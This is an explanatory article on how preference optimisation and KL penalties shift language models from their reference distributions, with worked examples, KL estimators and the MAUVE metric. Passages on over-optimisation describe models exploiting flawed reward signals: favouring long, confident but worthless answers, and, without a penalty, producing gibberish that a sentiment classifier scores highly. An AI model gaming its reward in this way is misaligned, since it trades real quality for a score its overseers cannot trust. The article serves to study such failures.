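# How preference optimisation moves a language model away from its training data, and whether the drift is a cost or a benefit

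## How preference training changes what a model writes

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, which produces a pretrained or base model. They then train it further to answer requests. A standard method for this is preference optimisation, in which the model learns from judgments of which of several outputs is better. Its outputs improve according to those judgments, but they also stop resembling the text it first learned from. Drift is the change in a model's output probabilities relative to a named starting point.

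*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gives the right name, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based charities and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models can supply the fact, but they assign different probabilities to the possible continuations. Stray web-page text is a likely continuation for the base model, because it often does come next on web pages, and a very unlikely one for Tülu 3.

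### Fitting a distribution to text

$\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to a whole answer $y$ after a prompt $x$. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of these probabilities over all possible answers.

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If a phrase continues with one word in seven of every ten occurrences, the loss is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of 0.7. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) states formally that a model that minimises this loss approximates the true conditional probabilities of the data.

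The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is the average of $\log(P/Q)$ over samples from $P$. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. The order matters because the samples come from the first distribution. The divergence becomes very large when $Q$ gives almost no probability to something that $P$ often produces, but it is barely affected by outputs that $Q$ produces and $P$ doesn't.

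Put the data first and the model second, and the divergence splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log \pi(y\mid x)]$$

The first term does not depend on the model, and the second, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy loss. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model.

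Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that a base model's continuations should vary about as much as people's do, because a short stretch of dialogue fits many possible speakers. They compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of conversations. The base models gave human turns roughly the same probability per token as they gave their own samples. The instruction-tuned versions gave their own outputs high probability and the human turns markedly less, even though the prompt told them to continue as the user. The comparison covers all the training after pretraining together, so it cannot show which stage caused the difference.

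Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually the first of those stages, keeps the pretraining loss but changes the data. Developers assemble example answers, written by people or by other models, and train the network to reproduce them. SFT therefore also minimises a KL divergence from data to model, with demonstrations in place of web text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using about 13,000 prompts for this stage and some 40 contractors to supply demonstrations and rankings. Even before any preference optimisation, the model's answers improved while its fit to held-out demonstrations worsened. The loss on those demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the training data, yet continuing to sixteen passes raised both the reward-model score and the ratings that people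 gave.

### Learning from comparisons

*Value Drifts* (2025) describes the common practice of applying preference optimisation after SFT, which makes training more stable and improves the final model. Preference optimisation uses comparisons between answers. To collect them, Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeller to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

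A reward model turns the pairs into a score. It is a network, usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and judgments is the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

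Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Equal scores predict an even split between the two answers, a gap of 1 predicts that people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training makes the recorded judgments as probable as possible by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues placed it at the average score of the demonstrations.

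Reinforcement learning then trains the language model against the scores. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the network so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The standard objective has a brake in it:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

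The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen earlier checkpoint, and the second term is the KL penalty, with strength β. Computing the divergence exactly would require summing over all possible texts, so trainers estimate it from sampled outputs. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say the penalty keeps the model writing the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

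### Three starting points

A statement that preference optimisation has moved a model is incomplete until it names where the model moved from. The candidates are the pretraining text (or the base model fitted to it), the demonstrations, and the SFT checkpoint. InstructGPT's training involves them all. SFT fits the demonstrations, the KL penalty measures distance from the SFT checkpoint, and a further term pulls the model back towards the pretraining text:

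$$+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining text}}[\log\pi(x)]$$

Ouyang and colleagues added this term because the model had become worse than GPT-3 at some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The term greatly reduced these declines, and labellers liked the outputs as much as before. The earlier version already had the KL penalty in its objective, so keeping the model near its SFT checkpoint had not been enough to preserve the base model's abilities.

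SFT also moves the model away from its pretraining text, and a penalty measured from the SFT checkpoint does not count that drift. The size of the drift varies. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, in OLMo-2 models as they wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT cut the branching factor by 42.3% and the preference stage cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT cut it by 14.9% and the preference stage by 25.6%. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) likewise found, in the later Olmo 3 family, that the stage at which diversity falls most steeply depends on the SFT data.

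*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as whether the final answer is correct. In experiments starting from Qwen2.5-32B, SFT substantially shifted the next-token probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did. This result doesn't carry over directly to preference training, which doesn't use automatic checks, but it shows that the SFT done beforehand can itself change a model substantially.

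SFT and preference optimisation can also affect calibration differently. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is in its answers and how often they are right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), the base model and the SFT-only model were better calibrated than the model trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on preference pairs without a reward model. The paper attributes this to the loss. Cross-entropy, used in both pretraining and SFT, is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data, while a preference loss is lowest at different probabilities.

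The reference model is usually the SFT checkpoint, but according to Lambert's book it can also be a previous reinforcement-learning checkpoint. In that case, a small reported KL divergence may leave out drift that happened before that checkpoint. Some preference methods use no reference model; *Value Drifts* gives SimPO (simple preference optimisation) as an example.

### The reward-tilted reference

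The penalised objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra give it. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. Both terms of $J$ are averages over the model's own outputs, so they combine:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The last expression is almost a KL divergence. What stands in the way is the denominator, whose values do not in general add up to 1. Let $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be their total and divide by it. With the prompt restored, this defines a proper distribution:

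$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on the model under training, training can improve the objective only by reducing the KL term, which is never negative and is zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues give the full derivation. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the reward-tilted reference, because it is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

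Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z$ and shows how strong the tilt is:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\times\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\Big)$$

At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. An answer that has probability zero under the reference model keeps probability zero, however high its reward.

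The formula has the shape of Bayes' rule, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it that way. The reference is the prior, the exponentiated reward serves as the evidence, and the tilted reference is the posterior. On this reading, drift is part of updating on evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) warns against confusing two divergences. Training aims to reduce the divergence between the model and the tilted reference to zero. The divergence between the model and the original reference appears in the penalty, and at the optimum it is still above zero unless the reward is the same for every answer.

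SFT and penalised reinforcement learning minimise KL divergences in opposite directions. SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\|\pi)$, with samples from the data. Its loss rises steeply if the model leaves out anything the data contains, which pushes the model to spread its probability. Penalised reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, with samples from the model. Its loss rises when the model writes things that the tilted reference $\pi^*$ makes improbable, but omissions raise it much less. A network that cannot reproduce $\pi^*$ exactly may therefore settle on one good kind of answer and drop others that $\pi^*$ still contains. This narrowing adds to any that the tilt itself causes.

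All of this assumes that training includes the penalty. Lambert lists recipes from 2026 that omit it, including those for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models. His own group's recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal also sets β to zero, after tests in which a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. When β is zero, any distribution confined to the highest-scoring answers is optimal, not just a tilted version of the reference distribution. How much of the reference distribution survives then depends on the path training takes.

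### Three answers, worked through

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Under the reference model, answer A has probability 0.70, B has 0.25 and C has 0.05. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the most likely answer has the lowest reward. The expected reward before training is 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.35.

Take β = 1. The multipliers $e^{r/\beta}$ are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which turn the three probabilities into 0.700, 0.680 and 0.369. These add up to Z = 1.749, and dividing by Z gives 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211. The expected reward is now 0.389 × 1 + 0.211 × 2 = 0.81. The divergence from the reference is

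$$0.400\ln\frac{0.400}{0.70}+0.389\ln\frac{0.389}{0.25}+0.211\ln\frac{0.211}{0.05}\approx-0.22+0.17+0.30=0.25\text{ nats}$$

At β = 0.5 the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6, with Z = 5.277. At β = 0.25 they are 1, 54.6 and 2,981, with Z = 163.4. The same steps give the rest of the table.

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL from reference, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
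| Reference | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.91 | 2.54 |

The reference model gives answer A seven times in ten. A is still narrowly the most likely answer at β = 1, but it is the least likely at β = 0.5 and appears less than once in 200 samples at β = 0.25. This drift is not an error, since the rewards are correct by assumption and the optimum is exact. The model has almost abandoned the reference's most probable answer because that answer was the worst of the three. With no drift, the average reward would have stayed at 0.35.

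Each additional nat of drift adds less reward. The first 0.25 nats add 0.46 to the expected reward, while lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 adds 0.52 but takes another 1.43 nats. A model that always gave answer C would get the full reward of 2 at a divergence of ln 20, or 3.00 nats. With β = 1, its reward minus the penalty would be −1.00, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged.

A model can also drift from its reference without losing variety. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, rises from 0.75 nats for the reference to 1.06 at β = 1, because the tilt moves probability from a dominant answer to two rarer ones. It then falls to 0.98 and 0.31 as β decreases further. The KL divergence also depends on its direction. At β = 0.25, it is 2.54 nats from model to reference and 3.70 from reference to model.

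### Direct preference optimisation in outline

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) runs the same algebra backwards. Solving the tilted-reference formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z$, which nobody can compute, cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

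$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

DPO needs no separate reward model and draws no new samples during training. Each update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with more weight on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The reference model is again the SFT model if one exists; otherwise, Rafailov and colleagues train a reference model on the preferred answers alone.

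In theory, DPO and penalised reinforcement learning have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the comparisons determine the rewards. But a real data set covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, and for each pair the DPO loss constrains only the difference between the two answers' log ratios, so both ratios can rise or fall together.

### Where the drift comes from

A single KL figure combines movement from different causes. Some of that movement follows from the reward, and in the three-answer example all of it does, with every nat accompanied by a gain in quality.

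Drift can do harm when the reward contains errors. Suppose, with the same numbers, that answer C is worthless but the reward model mistakenly scores it at 2, perhaps because it is long and confident. The tilted references don't change, since the formula treats a mistaken score like a correct one, and the measured reward still climbs from 0.35 to 1.91. True quality now equals the probability of B, which starts at 0.25, rises to 0.39 at β = 1, slips to 0.35 at β = 0.5 and ends at 0.08. This pattern, in which a little drift helps even with a faulty reward but more drift destroys the gain, is called over-optimisation. Some error is unavoidable. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of labellers left out of training with 69.6% accuracy. In bad cases the symptoms are obvious,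 and Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but reaches absurd answers.

The rest of the change is a side effect of the training method, which random rewards can isolate. If every answer receives a random score with the same average, the tilted reference is identical to the reference, so the model should not change. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3 on scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the models changed anyway. Training on a broad mix of prompts made outputs more random and damaged the models' abilities. Training on a narrow set of mathematics problems could improve results in mathematics, provided the model already gave the right answers high probability. The researchers' explanation is that probable answers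 are sampled more often, so chance rewards reinforce them more often.

Sampling can also prevent drift that would increase the reward. Clay and colleagues rewarded several models for producing one particular film quotation, with no credit for coming close. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced the quotation with a probability of about 3.5%, learned to do so after 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned, although the tilted-reference formula would have raised the quotation's probability in both models. When the reward gave partial credit for near misses, models could learn behaviour that they had almost never shown before training. DPO has a different bias because it does not sample during training. Clay and colleagues cite earlier work in which methods that learn from a fixed data set tended to concentrate probability on answers that were already likely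 under the base model.

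## Positive story continuations: measuring drift against reward

Drift can only be judged against what the model gained from it, and human ratings measure that gain only roughly. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) instead used a reward they could compute exactly for any text. The task was to continue a book excerpt in a positive tone.

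The model was a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 124 million parameters. The researchers first trained it further on BookCorpus, a large collection of books. They then gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens, and it wrote the next 24. The reward came from a classifier, a small neural network that they had trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The reward was the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gave to "positive". A reward of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a reward of 2 to 88% and a reward of 8 to 99.97%.

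Ziegler and colleagues measure drift from a reference model, which is GPT-2 after training on books, with its temperature set to 0.7. Temperature divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities, and a value below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. Because the reference model already includes the move from web pages to books and the lower temperature, neither counts as drift.

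Some runs trained directly on the classifier's score. Others imitated preference training by having a simulated rater always choose the continuation that the classifier scored highest, then training a reward model on those choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the second method raised the classifier's score nearly as much as the first. These runs all aimed for a KL divergence of 8 nats from the reference, and the researchers repeated each with five random seeds.

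A simple case shows how large a divergence of 8 nats is. Suppose a model produces only outputs from some set, with the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. If the reference model produces an output from that set with probability $q$, the divergence is exactly $\ln(1/q)$. In this case, 8 nats means that the model always produces a kind of output that the reference model would produce once in about 3,000 attempts.

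### The best reward at each level of drift

Since they knew the reward, Ziegler and colleagues could compare their trained models with the best possible ones. For a given β, the best model is the reward-tilted reference. They drew a large number of continuations from the reference model and gave each a weight of $e^{r/\beta}$. The weighted average of the rewards estimates what the optimum would earn:

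$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]\approx\frac{\sum_i r_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\beta}}$$

The same samples are enough to find the divergence. Under the tilted-reference formula, $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $r/\beta-\log Z$, and averaging over the optimum's outputs gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\beta}-\log Z$$

The average weight estimates $Z$. For the three-answer example at β = 1, the drift is 0.81 − ln 1.749 = 0.25 nats, which matches the direct calculation.

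Repeating the calculation for many values of β traces a curve of the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence. The slope at each point is β. If another nat of divergence could add more than β to the reward, accepting it would raise the penalised objective, so the point would not be the optimum. Lowering β moves the optimum to a higher KL divergence, where the curve is flatter.

No model can lie above this curve. After training on two million continuations, the models were well below it, and longer training closed most of the gap. A model below the curve gets less reward than a model on the curve that has drifted equally far. Part of its drift therefore added no reward, which can't be seen from its KL alone.

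Ziegler and colleagues could not extend the curve indefinitely, because samples from the reference rarely include the continuations that a strongly tilted distribution favours. At 8 nats, those continuations are typically about 3,000 times less likely under the reference than under the tilted distribution, and at 20 nats nearly 500 million times. The trained models' rewards kept rising at divergences too large to estimate this way, but their text became less natural.

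The curve is also based on the classifier's scores, which differ from readers' judgments. People preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to those from a model trained on the classifier's scores for 77% of the excerpts. A model could therefore be exactly on the curve and still write cheerful fiction poorly.

### Training without the penalty

With no KL penalty, the model reached an average reward of about 8, but its output was gibberish. It produced the same string for three unrelated excerpts, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier was trained on real reviews, so there was no reason to expect its scores for such text to be meaningful.

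The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over many outputs. It made the gibberish more varied. Writing out the KL penalty shows why the bonus was not enough:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy. The penalty therefore contains an entropy bonus and a second term that favours text that is likely under the reference model, and only the second term distinguishes a sentence from a random string.

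Ziegler and colleagues defined the task partly through the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The reward covered tone, and they relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. Closeness to the reference was therefore a rough measure of quality, which makes the experiment a favourable case for limiting drift. Where the reward already covers coherence and accuracy, distance from the reference is weaker evidence that the text has got worse.

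### Holding KL at a target

A fixed β does not fix the drift. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the researchers therefore chose the divergence in advance and let a controller adjust β during training:

$$e=\frac{D}{D^*}-1,\qquad \beta_{\text{new}}=\beta_{\text{old}}\,\big(1+0.1\;\mathrm{clip}(e)\big)$$

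Here $D$ is the current divergence and $D^*$ is the target. The error $e$ is the gap between them as a fraction of the target, and the clip limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 8 nats and a current value of 9, the error is 0.125 and β grows by 1.25%. At 12 nats the error would be 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2, so β grows by 2%. At that maximum rate, β takes 35 updates to double. The slow response stops a single noisy estimate from disrupting training.

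The controller lets researchers compare two reward models, or two amounts of human data, at equal drift. In the experiments with human raters, Ziegler and colleagues set the target drift to 10 nats for positive tone and 6 for vivid description. Researchers have since mostly returned to a small fixed β or no penalty. Lambert notes that TRL, a widely used training library, has removed its adaptive controller, and that Open Instruct, another training codebase, uses a fixed β of 0.05.

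### Estimating KL from samples

Both the controller and the penalty need an estimate of KL. Lambert gives the usual procedure in a few lines of code. The trained model writes an answer, and the code records the log probability that the trained model and the reference model each give to every token. Subtracting the reference model's total from the trained model's gives the log ratio for the whole answer. The average of this ratio over many answers estimates the divergence.

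The answers have to come from the trained model because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is an average over its outputs. A single answer gives a negative value when the reference model assigns it a higher probability than the trained model does. The true divergence is never negative, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that even an average over samples can fall below zero.

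Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators. Each uses the ratio $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a text or token drawn from the trained model:

$$k_1=-\ln\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\ln\rho$$

The first is the log ratio. The second is never negative and approximates the divergence well when the two distributions are close. The third adds $\rho-1$ to the first. This term averages to zero over the trained model's samples, so it doesn't change the mean, and it cancels much of the noise. It also keeps the estimate from going negative, because $\ln\rho$ never exceeds $\rho-1$.

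Suppose the next token must be "happy" or "sad". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The true divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.193 nats.

| Estimator | Value if "happy" is drawn | Value if "sad" is drawn | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
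| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

The estimator k1 is correct on average, but its typical error on one sample is almost three times the quantity it estimates. The estimator k2 is the least noisy, but its average is 11% too low. The estimator k3 is also correct on average, and its noise is about a third of k1's.

Schulman found a similar pattern with two bell-shaped distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. When the true divergence was 0.5, the bias of k2 was 25%, while k3 was still unbiased and slightly less noisy than k1.

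k3 is not always the better estimator. If the trained model draws a token that it gives a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives 0.5, then ρ is 500 and k3 is about 493, while k1 is −6.2. A few such tokens can dominate an average. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is also unbiased only on tokens drawn from the distribution being measured. On other tokens, such as those in a fixed set of human answers, it does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

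*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which reduces the noise further by replacing a random quantity with its conditional average. In the example above, that means calculating 0.193 from the two sets of probabilities, whichever word the model drew. For longer texts, the preceding tokens still have to be sampled, so some noise remains.

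### Using the estimate in training

An estimator that measures KL correctly can still push training in the wrong direction. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studied k1 and k3 both in the reward, where the estimate is part of an answer's score, and in the loss, where the software differentiates the estimate directly.

The placement matters because changing the model's parameters affects the average KL in two ways. It changes which answers the model writes, and it changes the log ratio of any given answer. An estimate in the reward captures only the first effect, and an estimate in the loss only the second. For k1 the second effect averages to zero:

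$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

The k1 estimator gives the correct gradient when it is placed in the reward, but in the loss it applies no penalty on average and adds noise. The k3 estimator doesn't give the intended gradient in either place. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, using four values of β and the initial model as the reference.

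| Estimator and placement | Average effect of the penalty on the update | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reduces KL from model to reference, as intended | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | None, apart from noise | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | The intended effect, plus a push that increases KL from reference to model | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Reduces KL from reference to model, token by token | Stable |

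Ziegler and colleagues put k1 in the reward. Putting k3 in the loss became popular later with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that many developers use with verifiable rewards. Both methods were stable, but putting k1 in the reward produced better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the advantage was larger in mathematics (15.9%) than in the sciences (3.7%). Shah and colleagues measured the trained models' entropy and reference-to-model KL, but neither explained the difference.

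They did not test k2, and they used automatic checks instead of preference judgments, so the gains may not be the same size in preference training. The argument about gradients still applies. Two papers that both report "a KL penalty with β = 0.05" may have used different training objectives, and one may have applied no effective penalty.

A penalty did not always help. Raising β lowered performance in the mathematics experiments, and the best run on a code-reasoning task had no penalty. But when the answers came from an out-of-date copy of the model, as often happens in large training runs, both stable arrangements prevented failures that occurred without a penalty.

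### What a KL figure leaves out

The KL divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token. A model that drifts by 0.1 nats per token has moved 30 nats over a 300-token answer. The story continuations had only 24 tokens, so 8 nats is 0.33 per token, a larger change at each step than in the 30-nat example. A model that learns to write longer answers will accumulate more KL divergence even if its drift per token stays the same. Dividing by length corrects for this but hides whether the drift is concentrated in a few tokens, which matters because one large change early in an answer can redirect everything after it.

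The figure is also an average over prompts. If training leaves the model's output distribution unchanged on nine prompts in ten and moves it by 80 nats on the tenth, the average is 8. Ziegler and colleagues measured drift on excerpts from books, so we can't tell from their 8 nats how the same model would continue a news report.

Temperature alone can produce apparent drift. If a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 changes these to 0.879 and 0.121, a divergence of 0.022 nats from the original pair. Over 300 such tokens, the divergence reaches 6.5 nats without any training. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this by applying the same temperature to the reference, but sampling at 0.7 and scoring the reference at 1 would include this apparent drift in the measurement.

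KL from model to reference also penalises omissions only lightly. If a model drops half of the reference's outputs, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, the KL is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Low KL is therefore poor evidence that the model has kept the reference's variety, and researchers measure diversity separately.

The KL divergence also doesn't show what changed. Restricting a model to outputs that the reference produces once in 3,000 attempts produces a divergence of 8 nats, whether those outputs are good or bad. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty in a way that still held the model close to natural language, so its text stayed fluent. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit continuations very low scores, so the model learned to write only those, even when the excerpt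 was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after training had finished.

### Distance from human text

KL from a reference model measures distance from that model. Finding out whether the outputs have become less like human writing requires comparing them with human texts, and ordinary KL is badly suited to this. Nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, and KL is infinite if the first distribution can produce a text that has zero probability under the second.

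*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure of the same name that deals with both problems. It starts with a sample of human texts and a sample of model texts. Another language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. An algorithm groups the embeddings into clusters, 500 by default, and counts the human and model texts in each. These counts give two distributions over the clusters, $P$ for the human texts and $Q$ for the model texts.

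MAUVE then compares each distribution with a mixture, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)$ is large when the model writes things that people do not, and $\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)$ is large when people write things that the model does not. Both are finite because the mixture contains everything in either distribution. Varying λ from 0 to 1 traces a curve with the coordinates

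$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\big)$$

The score is the area under the curve, with $c=5$ as the recommended scale. It reaches 1 only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose human texts are split equally between two clusters and the model writes only texts from the first. $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is then infinite. With λ = ½, the mixture puts 0.75 of its weight on the first cluster and 0.25 on the second. The divergence from the mixture is 0.288 for the model and 0.144 for the human texts, which gives the point (0.24, 0.49) on the curve. The score falls well below 1 even though every text the model writes could pass as human.

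In tests on web text, GPT-2 had a MAUVE score of 0.02 when it always chose the most likely next token, which produces repetitive prose, and 0.88 when it sampled from its full distribution. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, the rank correlation between MAUVE and people's judgments of which text was more human-like was 0.95. Changing the embedding model or the number of clusters hardly affected the ranking but did change the scores, so scores are comparable only within one set-up. All eight combinations used GPT-2 without preference training. Among such models, text that is more human-like also tends to be better, but the correlation can't show that this still holds after preference optimisation.

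Later work suggests that instruction tuning can move a model's output away from human text. Kang and colleagues had models continue human turns from three collections of online conversation. Base models had MAUVE scores of 0.95 to 0.97, and instruction-tuned versions scored substantially lower, by amounts that varied between collections. These scores measure similarity to what users write, though, and developers train assistants to write something else.

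Such comparisons also change the training data and the objective together, and much of the data may come from other models. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) avoids this problem by using only responses written by people. Optimising for human preferences still reduced coverage of human behaviour compared with giving the same responses equal weight, so some of the loss comes from the preference objective itself.

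Preference training can also bring a model closer to a chosen body of human text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024) compares generated political comments with real ones in German, French and Italian. Llama 3 without further training scored 0.08 for similarity, and ChatGPT scored 0.24. A model trained with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) scored highest by far, ahead of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. ORPO includes the SFT loss on the preferred answers, which may account for part of the improvement.

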